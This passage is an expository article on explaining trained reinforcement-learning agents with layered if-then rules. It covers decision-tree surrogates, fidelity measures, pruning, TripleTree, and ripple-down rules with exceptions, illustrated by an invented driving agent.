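# Layered rule explanations of learned policies: general rules, specific refinements, and their fidelity to the agent

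## What a layered rule explanation of a policy is

A layered rule explanation describes a trained agent's behavior with if-then rules at several levels of detail. A few general rules at the top cover most of what the agent does. More specific rules below them cover situations where the general ones are imprecise or wrong. A reader can stop at whichever level is detailed enough for their purpose.

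The agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the consequences of its actions. At each time step the agent receives a *state*, a list of features such as its speed and its distance from other objects, and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a *reward*, a number that is higher when things go well. One run from start to finish (a game, a landing, a drive) is an *episode*, and the total reward over an episode is its *return*. The *policy* is the function the agent uses to pick an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy until the return is high.

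For most current agents the policy is a neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights what, for example, a driving agent will do when the car ahead slows down. Researchers usually get around this by building a *surrogate*, a simpler, readable model that imitates the policy. They run the agent, log every state it visits and the action it takes there, and fit the surrogate to those pairs. In *ReShap*, for instance, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) logged 1,000 episodes for each of their agents, which played two Atari games and landed a simulated spacecraft.

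The surrogate is very often a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests on the features with an action at the end of every branch. A fitting algorithm chooses each test to separate the logged actions as cleanly as possible. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* that each path from the top of a tree to one of its ends (a *leaf*) amounts to one if-then rule, whose condition joins all the tests along the path. A *rule* is therefore a condition on the state together with the action that the agent supposedly takes when the condition holds.

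### Why a flat list falls short

A tree with 500 leaves is a list of 500 rules, and surrogates of roughly that size are common. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, described trees of under 1,000 nodes as relatively small. Their agents played Atari Pong and balanced a pole on a moving cart (the "cart-pole" task). They wanted trees that a computer could verify, and trees of this size are not very hard for a computer to verify, but they are hard for people to read. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, judged that these trees have too many rules to count as interpretable. Trees can grow large even when the task is easy. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, capped trees at 1,024 leaves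 and found that even the cart-pole tree grew far beyond what the task needs.

The list has to be short to be readable. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), which concerns trees as policies, ties readability to "simulatability", meaning that a person can contemplate the whole model at once, which is possible only if the tree is small enough. *RGMDT* (2024), on extracting trees from single agents and teams, sets the limit at a depth below 6, which it equates with 64 leaves. Sixty-four rules are still a lot to keep in mind, and the number of leaves is only a rough guide to readability. Ringer and Tokic concede that a larger tree built on clear features may be easier to read than a smaller one built on obscure features.

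Shortening the list makes it cruder. Ringer and Tokic pruned their trees step by step and ran each smaller tree in place of the agent. On a lunar-landing task, the tree with 1,024 leaves earned about 90% of the original agent's return, a tree with 116 leaves earned 52%, and one with 32 leaves earned 78%. Scores vary so much between episodes that some of this unevenness may be noise. In most of their environments, the return dropped sharply once pruning went past a certain point. That point depends on the task. Kohler and colleagues found that trees of 64 nodes matched or beat the network on six of eight Atari games, while trees of the same kind could not control two simulated walking robots, Walker2d and Hopper.

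In *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021) condensed a Mario agent trained on a single level into ten rules, seven of which end in "jump". Jumping is the best action more often than any other, so the rules summarise single decisions well. But Mario has to move right to finish the level, and the rules earned poor returns when they were used to play the game. The list is also harder to read than its length suggests, because the rules apply in order. The full condition for the ninth rule, for example, is its own test plus the negations of the eight rules before it.

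Coppens and colleagues responded by adding a layer of more specific rules, which they call children, under the rules that had led to mistakes. They kept the ten original rules as an overview. With the children included, following the rules produced returns close to the agent's over 50 episodes. Readers still need the longer list for details, but they can use the short one to find the relevant part.

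### An invented driving agent

A hypothetical agent drives a car and has two actions, keep speed and brake. Its log holds 1,000 states. The *rule tree* below arranges the rules in levels. The figures for each rule give the number of states where the agent takes the rule's action, out of all the states the rule covers.

- Always: keep speed (765 of 1,000)
  - Long gap to the car ahead: keep speed (680 of 700)
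    - No pedestrian: keep speed (680 of 680)
    - Pedestrian: brake (20 of 20)
  - Short gap: brake (215 of 300)
    - Gap closing: brake (210 of 220)
    - Lead car pulling away: keep speed (75 of 80)

Cutting the tree at a given depth produces one *level* of the explanation. The top level has a single rule, "keep speed", which matches the agent in 765 states (76.5%). A split on the gap gives two rules, which match the agent in 680 + 215 = 895 states (89.5%). The four rules at the bottom match it in 985 states (98.5%).

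These percentages are the *fidelity* of each level: the share of states in which the explanation gives the action that the agent takes. Qian and colleagues write it as

$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{\pi}(s) = \pi(s)\},$$

where $S$ is the set of states, $\pi(s)$ the agent's action in state $s$, $\hat{\pi}(s)$ the surrogate's, and the term under the sum equals 1 when the two agree and 0 otherwise. Guidotti and colleagues keep fidelity apart from accuracy, which compares a model's output with the correct answer. The difference matters for agents that make mistakes. In five logged states the invented agent brakes behind a car that is pulling away. Those may well be blunders, and a surrogate with perfect fidelity would reproduce every one of them.

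Two further measures apply to single rules as well as to whole levels. *Coverage* is the share of states to which a rule applies (for a level, to which at least one of its rules applies). *Precision* is the share of those covered states in which the agent takes the rule's action. "Long gap: keep speed" has a coverage of 70% and a precision of 680/700, or 97.1%. "Short gap: brake" covers the other 30% with a precision of only 215/300, or 71.7%. When exactly one rule applies in every state, the fidelity of the level is the sum of coverage times precision:

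$$0.70 \times 0.971 + 0.30 \times 0.717 \approx 0.895.$$

The sum also shows that 85 of the 105 states the gap level gets wrong fall under "Short gap: brake", so that is the branch to open for more detail.

The remaining 20 errors are the states with a pedestrian in the road, where the gap level has the car keep its speed. Correcting them adds only two percentage points of fidelity because the measure weights all states equally. But these are *critical states*, in which the choice of action strongly affects the outcome. Bastani and colleagues give the example of cart-pole, where an agent that lets the pole hit the ground loses all future reward.

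Equal weighting also makes high figures easy to reach when one action dominates. The rule that scores 76.5% here never brakes. One of the agents that Qian and colleagues trained on Ms. Pac-Man repeated a single action throughout its logged games, so every surrogate matched it trivially. They rightly set those results aside as uninformative.

### How a specific rule relates to the general rule above it

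A *parent rule* is a general rule with more specific rules beneath it, and a *child rule* covers only some of the states its parent covers. A child can replace, override or narrow its parent.

In a decision tree, the child rules replace their parent. They divide all of the parent's states among themselves, so the parent's action no longer applies once the reader goes down a level. For example, the rules for a closing gap and for a car pulling away replace "Short gap: brake."

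An *exception* is a child rule whose action differs from its parent's. It overrides the parent where it applies, and the parent stays in force everywhere else. With exceptions, the driving example needs three rules instead of four: keep speed, except brake when the gap is short and closing, and brake when the gap is long and there is a pedestrian. The fidelity is still 98.5%. Liu, Hu and Hsu (2000), in *Intuitive Representation of Decision Trees Using General Rules and Exceptions*, proposed this kind of rewriting for decision trees in general, long before anyone extracted trees from neural agents, and reported that it simplified the trees dramatically.

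A *refinement* keeps the parent's action and narrows its condition. Narrowing "Short gap: brake" to "Short gap and closing: brake" lowers coverage from 30% to 22% and raises precision from 71.7% to 95.5%. The effect on the whole explanation depends on whether the parent remains as a fallback. If it does, the explanation gives the same action as before in every state, and the reader learns only where the parent is reliable. If the refinement stands alone, no rule covers the 80 states with a car pulling away, and the fidelity of the gap level falls from 89.5% to 89.0% even though the remaining rules are more precise.

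Replacing and overriding have different effects when someone deletes a rule. Deleting the rule for pedestrians from the tree leaves 20 states without an action and lowers coverage to 98%. In the version with exceptions, the general rule then applies, and the car keeps its speed towards the pedestrian. Fidelity is 96.5% in both cases, but a missing answer is much safer than a wrong one for anyone who relies on the rules.

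Real rule trees mix these relations, and authors use the words in different ways. In a toy example by Coppens and colleagues, an agent crosses a 20-by-20 grid to the top right corner while avoiding mud near the middle. Two general rules summarise its policy: go right until the last column, then go up. Under "go right", their method produced narrower rules that also go right, which are refinements, and rules that go up or down around the mud, which are exceptions. Coppens and colleagues call the whole second phase "refinement". In their Mario rules, one child rule changes "jump" to "right", so it is also an exception.

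### Matching the actions and matching the computation

A fidelity of 98.5% shows that the rules nearly always give the agent's action in the logged states, but not that the agent computes anything like "gap" or "closing". Suppose the driving network actually responds to the brake lights of the car ahead. In the log, those lights are almost always on when the gap is closing, so the rules and the network agree. They would disagree behind a car with broken brake lights, and we could not predict this from the fidelity figure.

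Guidotti and colleagues describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and turned out to recognise wolves by the snow in the background. A surrogate with rules about ears and muzzles might have matched its classifications well on those photographs while giving a completely wrong account of how it worked.

According to Guidotti and colleagues, machine learning researchers have mostly tried to describe how black boxes work, while data mining researchers have been more interested in explaining their decisions without knowing the details inside. Fitting rules to a log of states and actions belongs with the data mining approach, since it uses no information about the network's interior. Many different mechanisms could produce actions that agree well with the rules, so identifying the network's actual mechanism requires other evidence.

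### Explaining a trained agent or training a readable one

Rules can also be the policy itself. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, train a decision tree directly for high return instead of training it to imitate a network. Fidelity is not an issue because the tree is the agent, but how well it performs remains an open question.

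Extraction can serve to replace a policy or to explain it, which causes some confusion. Bastani and colleagues fit a tree to a network so that they can run the tree instead and prove things about it. They would welcome a tree that outperforms its network, but for someone who wants to understand the network, the better performance is a warning that the tree may not describe it closely. Ringer and Tokic report a lunar-landing tree that averaged a return of 233 where the network averaged 149, a gap large enough to show that the tree is not a close description of how the network lands. On a similar task, Qian and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the features. It earned almost twice the agent's return and agreed with the agent in 73.0% of states.

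*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers from the years up to 2024 and counts 88 works on interpretable policies. Of these, 54 train a policy that is readable by design and 34 fit a surrogate to an opaque one, though the survey's figures for the separate types of surrogate add up to 35. Decision trees are the most common surrogate, with 17 works, followed by graphs with nine. Only two works use plain sets of rules as surrogates, although 12 use them for policies that are readable by design. Anyone who wants a layered explanation of an existing agent will therefore mostly start from trees.

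Evidence that such explanations help people is much scarcer. Among the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within the field, 55 compare their explanations with another method's, and 55 include a user study.

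## Growing rules from general to specific with a decision tree

The algorithms behind most surrogate trees work from the general to the specific. They start with one node that holds the whole log, split its states in two with a yes-or-no test, and keep splitting the parts. Every node stands for a rule, so a finished tree contains several coarser explanations of the agent above the detailed one at its leaves. The standard algorithm is CART ("classification and regression trees"), from 1984.

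### Choosing a split

CART starts from the logged pairs of states and actions. It tries every feature and every threshold, such as "gap below 20 metres", and scores the two groups of states that each test would produce by how mixed the agent's actions are within them. The usual measure, *Gini impurity*, is

$$I = 1 - \sum_{a} p_a^2,$$

where $p_a$ is the share of the group's states in which the agent takes action $a$. Impurity is 0 when the agent does the same thing in every state. With two actions it peaks at 0.5, when the group is evenly divided. The score of a split is the drop in impurity from the node to its two children, counting each child in proportion to its size:

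$$Q = I_N - \left(\frac{n_0}{n}\, I_0 + \frac{n_1}{n}\, I_1\right).$$

The invented driving agent keeps its speed in 765 of 1,000 states and brakes in 235, so the impurity at the top is $1 - 0.765^2 - 0.235^2 \approx 0.360$. Splitting on the gap gives 700 long-gap states (680 keep speed, 20 brake) with an impurity of 0.056, and 300 short-gap states (85 keep speed, 215 brake) with an impurity of 0.406. The weighted average is $0.7 \times 0.056 + 0.3 \times 0.406 \approx 0.161$, a drop of 0.199. If pedestrians appear only in the 20 long-gap states where the agent brakes for them, splitting on pedestrians would lower the impurity only to 0.336, so CART splits on the gap.

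The search then repeats inside each child. It stops at a node when all the node's states share one action, or when the tree reaches a limit on its depth or size. CART is called *greedy* because it never revises an earlier split, which also makes it fast. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) explains that the algorithm only has to sort each feature's values and run through the sorted list once per layer.

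Scoring splits by impurity works better than counting errors, though counting errors seems simpler. Suppose an agent keeps its speed in 90 of 100 states and brakes in the other 10, and a test separates 50 states where it always keeps its speed from 50 that include all 10 where it brakes. Both halves get the label "keep speed", so the number of errors stays at 10 and the split shows no improvement. The Gini impurity falls from 0.18 to 0.16 because all the braking is now in one half, where a later test can isolate it. On 109 classification datasets, none of them from agents, van der Linden and colleagues found that greedy trees grown using Gini impurity or similar measures were significantly more accurate than those grown using error counts.

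### Reading levels off the tree

CART needs actions only at the leaves. For a layered explanation, every node is labeled with the majority action among its states, like "Long gap: keep speed" and "Short gap: brake" in the driving example, so cutting the tree at any depth gives complete rules.

Each finer rule is nested within a single coarser one, so a reader who opens "Short gap: brake" finds only short-gap rules underneath. Fidelity on the logged states cannot fall from one level to the next, because a child keeps its parent's label unless another label matches the agent at least as often on the child's states. Fidelity can fall on states outside the log, since a deep split may fit only chance patterns in the log.

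A deeper level can also bring no gain. The split of 90 and 10 above produces two refinements, which show only that the parent rule is always right in one half and right 80% of the time in the other.

The order in which the tree grows gives another way to cut it. CART normally finishes one branch before it starts the next, so a cap on the number of leaves can leave one side of the tree detailed and the other with few splits. *Best-first* growth instead splits the leaf with the most impurity left, measured as its number of states times its Gini impurity. After the split on the gap, the short-gap node has a score of $300 \times 0.406 = 121.8$ and the long-gap node 38.9, so the short-gap node is split first. Its children have scores of 19.1 (closing) and 9.4 (pulling away), so the long-gap node is split next, and the pedestrian rule is added last. Undoing the splits in reverse order gives explanations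 with four, three, two and one rules, with fidelities of 98.5%, 96.5%, 89.5% and 76.5%, whereas cutting by depth skips the version with three rules.

The pedestrian rule comes last because its 20 states contribute little impurity, even if they matter a lot. If each pedestrian state is given the weight of four ordinary ones, the long-gap node scores 143.2 and overtakes the short-gap node. Choosing the weights therefore means deciding which behaviour the upper levels should describe. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026), which concerns overloaded language-model services that can save capacity by giving lower-quality answers, starts from an optimal policy already computed for every state on a grid. It then fits a CART tree in which each state is weighted by how often the policy visits it. In *dtControl 2+ε* (2026), Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues also offer weights by importance, such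 as the difference in outcome between the best and worst actions in a state. With these weights, a rare but critical state can shape the top of the tree. VIPER, the extraction method of Bastani and colleagues, also gives extra weight to states where the choice of action matters.

### TripleTree: grouping states by action, value and movement

A log holds more than actions. Bewley and Lawry (2020), in *TRIPLETREE*, grow trees whose nodes group states that are alike in three respects: what the agent does, how much reward follows, and how the state changes next. They treat the agent as a black box and use only an ordered log of states, actions and rewards. From it they compute two further quantities for each time step $t$. The *value* is the sum of rewards from that step on, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$:

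$$V_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T} \gamma^k R_{t+k},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps left in the episode. The state change is $D_t = S_{t+1} - S_t$, which has one entry per feature.

Each quantity has its own impurity. For actions it is Gini impurity, or the variance if the action is a continuous number such as a throttle setting. For value it is the variance. For the state change it is the sum of the variances of all the features, scaled so that features with large numbers do not dominate. A candidate split gets three scores, $Q^{(A)}$, $Q^{(V)}$ and $Q^{(D)}$, each calculated like $Q$ above. Bewley and Lawry divide each by the corresponding impurity at the top of the tree, to put them on a common scale, and add them up with a weight vector $\theta$:

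$$Q^* = \theta_A \frac{Q^{(A)}}{I^{(A)}_{\text{root}}} + \theta_V \frac{Q^{(V)}}{I^{(V)}_{\text{root}}} + \theta_D \frac{Q^{(D)}}{I^{(D)}_{\text{root}}}.$$

With $\theta = [1, 0, 0]$, the tree is an ordinary decision tree of the policy. With $[0, 1, 0]$ it predicts future reward, and with $[0, 0, 1]$ it models how the state changes. The tree grows best-first, splitting the leaf with the most remaining impurity, where $\theta$ also weights the impurities being combined. Leaves are chosen without checking whether any available split would remove that impurity.

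Once the tree is complete, TripleTree adds *transition probabilities* between leaves. The rules give the agent's action in each region, and the transition probabilities show where it tends to go next. For each leaf, TripleTree takes all the visits in the log, where a visit is an unbroken run of states in that leaf, and calculates the share that end with a move to each other leaf. If the driving agent visits the leaf for "long gap, no pedestrian" 40 times and moves from there to the leaf for "gap closing" 30 times, the transition probability is 0.75, however long the visits lasted. TripleTree stores the average length of the visits separately.

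Bewley and Lawry first tried this on a simulated road with a wall at each end. The state consists of position (0 to 3) and speed (−0.1 to 0.1), and the only actions are a small acceleration to the left or right. Hitting a wall ends the episode. The conference version of the paper, Bewley and Lawry (2021), lists the rewards for the four variants they used. The first two reward speed and give 1.5 for hitting a wall, but in one of them only the left wall counts. The third gives 10 for either wall and penalises speed. The fourth rewards speed but subtracts 100 for hitting a wall, so its agent swings back and forth around the middle. Bewley and Lawry calculated the optimal policy for each variant on a 30-by-30 grid rather than using neural networks. They then logged 10,000 samples per agent from random starting points and grew trees of up to 200 leaves under different weightings.

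As expected, trees that used action impurity alone had the lowest action error. Equal weights gave virtually the same action error at 200 leaves, but the gap was larger for smaller trees and widest at around 50 to 100 leaves. *RGMDT* puts the limit of readability at 64 leaves, so including value and movement may make a readable list of rules less accurate about the agent's actions. Value predictions suffered more from the compromise than action predictions did. In some regions the future reward varied a lot while the action stayed the same, so the best splits for predicting each were in different places. Bewley and Lawry tested 21 weightings and chose $[0.2, 0.6, 0.2]$ as a good compromise for the road. Splitting on movement alone also predicted actions well, but only because an acceleration is by definition a change in speed, which is one of the two features.

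TripleTree gives three kinds of explanation. A *factual* explanation lists the boundaries of the current leaf. In one example, the agent accelerates to the right because its position is between 1.1 and 1.32 and its speed is between 0.021 and 0.045. A *counterfactual* explanation gives a change that would have led to a different action, here a speed of at least 0.045. Many such changes usually exist, so TripleTree picks the smallest of those that alter the fewest features. A *temporal* explanation accounts for a switch between two consecutive steps, for example that the agent reversed its acceleration because its position passed 1.48. For these, TripleTree requires every state in the box between the stated boundary and the new state to have the new action, because the smallest counterfactual change may point away from where the agent actually went. Bewley and Lawry had implemented this only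 for states with two features.

Bewley and Lawry also tested a neural network that lands a simulated spacecraft, with eight features and two continuous engine controls. They logged 100,000 observations, grew a tree with equal weights to 1,000 leaves, and chose the 450-leaf version based on its errors on held-out data. The errors were well above zero, especially for predictions of movement, but the tree still exposed a flaw in the agent. The task is symmetric, yet the agent collected more reward when it approached from the left. From the right it took wider approaches, sometimes missed the landing zone and had to shuffle along the ground into place. Because 450 rules are too many to read, Bewley and Lawry found this by plotting the leaves and simulating likely paths between them. They did not cut the tree at coarser levels, but this is possible with a tree grown best-first if every node keeps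 its own three predictions.

### Pruning back to shorter explanations

Instead of stopping early, one can grow a large tree and cut it back. *Cost-complexity pruning* charges a price $\lambda$ for every leaf and looks for the version of the tree that minimises

$$\text{share of wrong actions} + \lambda \times \text{number of leaves}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the full tree is optimal, and as $\lambda$ increases, smaller pruned trees become optimal. To find all of these trees, we calculate for each internal node how much the error would increase per leaf removed if that node became a leaf. We then collapse the node with the smallest increase and repeat the calculation until a single rule remains.

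In the driving tree, collapsing the long-gap node removes one leaf and brings back the 20 pedestrian errors, which raises the error rate by 0.020. Collapsing the short-gap node also removes one leaf but raises the errors from 15 to 85, an increase of 0.070. Collapsing the whole tree removes three leaves and adds 220 errors, or 0.073 per leaf. Pruning therefore starts with the long-gap node, which adds the least error per leaf removed. In the remaining three-leaf tree, collapsing the short-gap node still adds 0.070 per leaf and collapsing the whole tree now adds 0.100, so the short-gap node is next. Collapsing the last split adds 0.130. A penalty per leaf between 0.020 and 0.070 therefore selects the three-rule explanation, and a penalty between 0.070 and 0.130 selects the two-rule one.

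Each tree in the sequence is made by collapsing a node in the previous one, so the trees are nested. Here the pruning sequence reverses the order of best-first growth, but the two orders can differ because growth ranks nodes by impurity and pruning ranks them by errors. Pruning can also remove several leaves in one step, which skips some tree sizes.

Pruning that counts only errors first removes the rule about pedestrians, which was added last as the tree grew. Kinská and colleagues instead prune according to the consequences of the tree's decisions. Their tool considers every node whose two children are both leaves, replaces each in turn with a single leaf, and calculates how well the resulting tree would perform as a policy. It keeps the replacement that reduces performance the least and repeats the process until the next replacement would push the total loss past a limit $\varepsilon$.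 The pedestrian rule therefore stays in the tree if the penalty for running over a pedestrian is large enough.

In one example, a robot on a hillside grid has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and every move has a 10% chance of sliding it south. An exact tree of the optimal policy has 33 nodes. Leaving out states where the choice makes no difference, such as those the robot never reaches, gives a tree of 21 nodes that performs just as well. Allowing the chance of success to fall by 0.001 gives a tree of five nodes, which takes the robot up to the top edge, then right, then down. With a limit of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 30 of 38 benchmark models, such as network protocols, had trees of at most 15 nodes. In 18 of those 30, the tree was a single node, which recommends one action wherever it is available and a random choice elsewhere.

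The tool that produces these short trees needs a complete model of the environment with all its probabilities, which is rarely available for a trained agent. More importantly, the tool can change the policy. Where several actions are equally good, it can choose whichever makes the tree smaller, and the $\varepsilon$ allowance also permits slightly worse actions. The five-node tree describes a good way to cross the hillside, but the original policy may act differently in many states. Anyone who uses such a tree to explain a particular agent has to measure the tree's fidelity to that agent separately.

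### Diagonal boundaries

CART tests one feature at a time, so each rule covers a box in feature space. Many sensible policies have boundaries that boxes cannot match exactly. Suppose an agent brakes whenever its speed exceeds the gap, with both features scaled from 0 to 1 and all combinations equally common. The boundary between braking and keeping speed is the diagonal of a square. A tree can only approximate that diagonal with a staircase, even though one sentence describes the policy completely.

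The best first split is at the middle of either feature. It lowers the impurity from 0.5 to 0.375 and misclassifies a quarter of the states. Later splits add steps to the staircase. If we cut the square into equal strips and cut each strip once, where the diagonal crosses its middle, a tree with $L$ leaves still misclassifies $1/(2L)$ of the states. The error is 12.5% with four leaves and 3.1% with 16. Halving the error takes twice as many rules. No single rule contains the comparison between speed and gap, so a reader would have to notice the staircase to understand the policy.

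Van der Linden and colleagues ran a test of this kind on artificial data with slanted boundaries. With more data, CART without a depth limit grew much larger trees that were only slightly more accurate.

The usual remedy is to supply a better feature. The driving example does this with "gap closing", which means that the agent's car is faster than the car ahead. If the log contained only the two speeds, the boundary between "closing" and "pulling away" would be a diagonal, and the tree would have to replace its single test with a staircase of tests on individual speeds. Kinská and colleagues take candidate tests from the formal description of the environment, where such comparisons may already appear. The ORCAID method instead uses *oblique* splits, which test a weighted sum of features and so can represent slanted boundaries directly.

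### How far greedy trees fall short

Trees of this type fit a diagonal boundary poorly, whichever splits one chooses. Greedy growth can also miss a small tree that fits perfectly. Suppose an agent turns left when exactly one of two lights is on, and all four combinations are equally common. Four rules reproduce this policy, but a test on either light alone leaves both halves evenly mixed and scores zero. CART may therefore start with an irrelevant feature that scores slightly higher by chance.

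Algorithms for *optimal* trees avoid this by searching all trees of a given size. In the largest comparison, on 109 datasets, van der Linden and colleagues found that optimal trees with depth limits of three, four and five were more accurate on new data than CART trees with the same limits, by an average of 1.3, 1.6 and 1.7 percentage points. Without a depth limit, CART was slightly more accurate than the optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were about five times as large. On artificial data generated from a tree with eight leaves, CART needed 11 leaves to reach perfect accuracy. The losses in accuracy are modest for most purposes, but a fivefold increase in size matters a great deal when people have to read the rules. The datasets were ordinary yes-or-no classification problems, so the figures are only a rough guide to how much greedy growth reduces fidelity to an agent.

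Comparisons on policies show much bigger differences, mostly because the non-greedy method can also choose a simpler policy. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) searches for the best-performing tree of a given depth. In a slippery maze, the optimal policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth 4, while another policy takes 13.3 steps and fits into a tree of depth 2. On a model of a consensus protocol, the search found a tree 38 times smaller than the one that dtControl, the predecessor of Kinská and colleagues' tool, grew greedily. The smaller tree scored 0.93 on a scale where 0 is random behavior and 1 is optimal. But dtControl had to reproduce a fixed policy exactly, while the search could choose any policy, so the factor of 38 reflects both the effect of greedy growth and the choice of a simpler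 policy. On two other models, one of them tic-tac-toe, the search's optimal tree had more nodes than the greedy one.

Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, argue that imitating a complex policy wastes a small tree's capacity, because the tree copies decisions that have no effect on the reward. They prefer to optimise the tree's return directly, as Vos and Verwer do. But an explanation of the agent has to cover those decisions too. A trained agent may have a complicated policy even when an equally good simple one exists. A faithful tree then has to be large, and its size reflects the complexity of the agent's policy.

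Direct optimisation also takes a lot of computation. Vos and Verwer's method, OMDT, puts the whole environment and the tree into one large optimisation problem. Xiong and colleagues put its limits at about 10,000 states and depths of around five to seven, while Kinská and colleagues write that it does not scale beyond depth 3. Xiong and colleagues break the problem into rounds. Each round estimates the value of every state under the current tree and then finds the best tree for those estimates. They report that this is about ten times faster than existing approaches.

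Optimal trees have another drawback for layered explanations: the best tree of depth 3 need not contain the best tree of depth 2, so a reader who asks for more detail may get an entirely different set of tests. Andriushchenko and colleagues begin each deeper search with trees that extend the best shallower one, but only to save time, and the result need not extend that tree. Another of their procedures suits layered explanations better. It starts from a large greedy tree, holds everything outside one branch fixed, and searches for a smaller replacement for that branch. On a network protocol with 1.5 million states, repeating this over many branches cut the tree from 236 internal nodes to 22 and reduced performance by less than 1%. The same approach could keep the general rules of a greedy tree in place and shorten the specific ones beneath them, if the search optimized agreement with the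 agent instead of performance.

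## General rules with nested exceptions

Exceptions, unlike the branches of a decision tree, leave the general rule above them in force, and an exception can have exceptions of its own. With nested exceptions, the policy of the invented driving agent becomes:

- Keep speed
  - except with a short gap: brake
    - except when the lead car is pulling away: keep speed
  - else, with a pedestrian in the road: brake

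This nested version has three conditions: short gap, pulling away and pedestrian. A flat list needs eight, because it takes four rules with two conditions each, such as "if the gap is long and there is no pedestrian, keep speed". Both versions match the agent in 98.5% of the logged states.

That comparison slightly overstates the advantage of exceptions, since the decision tree for this agent also needs only three tests when drawn as a diagram. Exceptions save more when a tree would have to repeat their conditions in several branches. Suppose an agent keeps its speed unless A and B both hold, or C and D both hold. Two exceptions with four conditions in total describe this completely. A tree that starts with A has to test for C and D in two places, once where A is false and once where A is true but B is false. It needs six tests and seven leaves, and starting with another condition does not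 make it smaller.

### Ripple-down rules

The nested list above is a small set of *ripple-down rules*. *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (Brameld, Castro and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to systems that let pathologists teach a computer to interpret blood tests. An expert who disagrees with a conclusion adds a correction where the rules went wrong and leaves the existing rules unchanged.

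*Ripple Down Rules for Question Answering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Pham, 2015) describes how such rules produce an answer. Each rule has up to two links, "except" and "else" (called "false" in the paper). A case starts at the default rule, whose condition always holds. At each rule, the case follows the except link if the condition holds and the else link if it fails. When there is no link to follow, the answer comes from the last rule whose condition held.

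For example, in a state with a short gap that is closing, the default rule holds, so evaluation follows its except link to "short gap", which also holds. The next rule, "pulling away", fails and has no else link. The last rule that held was "short gap", so the output is its action, "brake".

The rules for the driving agent could start with the default, "keep speed", and grow through three corrections. The first disagreement comes when the agent brakes because the gap is short and closing. We add "short gap: brake" as an exception and store the state with it as a *cornerstone case*. Later, the agent keeps its speed behind a car that is pulling away, but the rules now give "brake". The gap is growing in this state and closing in the cornerstone case, so we use that difference as the condition of the next exception. The third disagreement involves a pedestrian and a long gap. The default applies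 to this state, but "short gap" fails and is the last rule tested, so we add the correction to its else link. If that rule had held, we would have used its except link.

Brameld and colleagues used this procedure to teach a system that assigns goals to ambulances, fire brigades and police in a simulated city after an earthquake. A human trainer pauses the simulation, rewinds it if necessary, and picks the right goal. The system shows the new case next to an old one that the current rule handled correctly, and the trainer chooses which difference matters. The researchers built rules on a test city with three agents and extended them on a map of Kobe with 90 agents. They then ran the same rules on a map of Montreal without further corrections.

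The rules in that system copy a person's judgment. A trained policy could take the trainer's place, since anyone with access to it can check which action it takes in a given state, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that programs can build ripple-down rules automatically. But the trainer also identifies the relevant difference between two cases. Two driving states may differ in the weather, the lane and the color of the car ahead as well as in the gap, and a program cannot determine from one pair which difference affects the agent's action. It needs many states to do that, and the FOLD algorithms described below take this approach.

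### How the meaning of a rule depends on its neighbors

If a rule has exceptions, readers can't tell from its wording alone where it applies. In the driving example, each rule covers the states that reach it and meet its condition, but it applies only to those that none of its exceptions cover.

| Rule | States covered | Precision over all of them | States decided | Precision over those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
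| Keep speed | 1,000 | 76.5% | 680 | 100% |
| Short gap: brake | 300 | 71.7% | 220 | 95.5% |
| Pulling away: keep speed | 80 | 93.8% | 80 | 93.8% |
| Pedestrian: brake | 20 | 100% | 20 | 100% |

The rule "Short gap: brake" has mediocre precision on its own and good precision with its exception applied, although its wording doesn't change. Readers who use only the general rules need the precision measured without exceptions, while readers who use the whole structure need the precision measured with them. Quoting the higher figure beside a summary that omits the exceptions would make the summary look much better than it is.

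The levels also differ from those of the decision tree. The default alone matches the agent in 76.5% of states. Adding the two exceptions directly beneath it gives 680 + 215 + 20 = 915 states, or 91.5%, and the exception to the exception raises this to 98.5%. The tree's middle level reached 89.5% and left out the pedestrians. Here the pedestrian rule is one level higher because it corrects the default directly.

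When a rule applies depends on neighboring rules as well as those underneath it. "Pedestrian: brake" is on the else link of "short gap", so it applies only when the gap is long. If a pedestrian steps out while the gap is short and the lead car is pulling away, the rules give "keep speed". The log contains no such state, so the error does not affect fidelity, but a person who reads "with a pedestrian in the road: brake" would probably expect the rule to hold everywhere.

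The same thing happens in Brameld and colleagues' rules for buildings. The first exception sends someone to scout any unscouted building, and the firefighting rules follow it on else links. An unscouted building that is on fire therefore gets a scout before it gets a fire engine. The trainer may well have wanted this order, but readers couldn't tell that from the firefighting rules alone.

This kind of reading is laborious when exceptions are deeply nested. Nguyen and colleagues show part of a rule tree for analyzing English questions, built from 170 examples, with exceptions five levels deep. The tree tests one ordinary question ("Who are the partners involved in AKT project?") against nine rules, five of which hold, before it returns a result.

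### Learning defaults and exceptions from data

FOLD is a family of algorithms that learn such structures from many examples at once. *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories* (2017) introduced the first version. It outputs a set of *default rules*, which in this literature means any rules that hold unless an exception applies, not just the top one. In the standard example, birds fly unless they are abnormal, and penguins are abnormal birds. A bird counts as "not abnormal" if no rule shows that it is abnormal, a convention logicians call *negation as failure*. *FOLD-SE* (Wang and Gupta, 2022) adds imaginary "super-penguins" that can fly, an exception to the exception.

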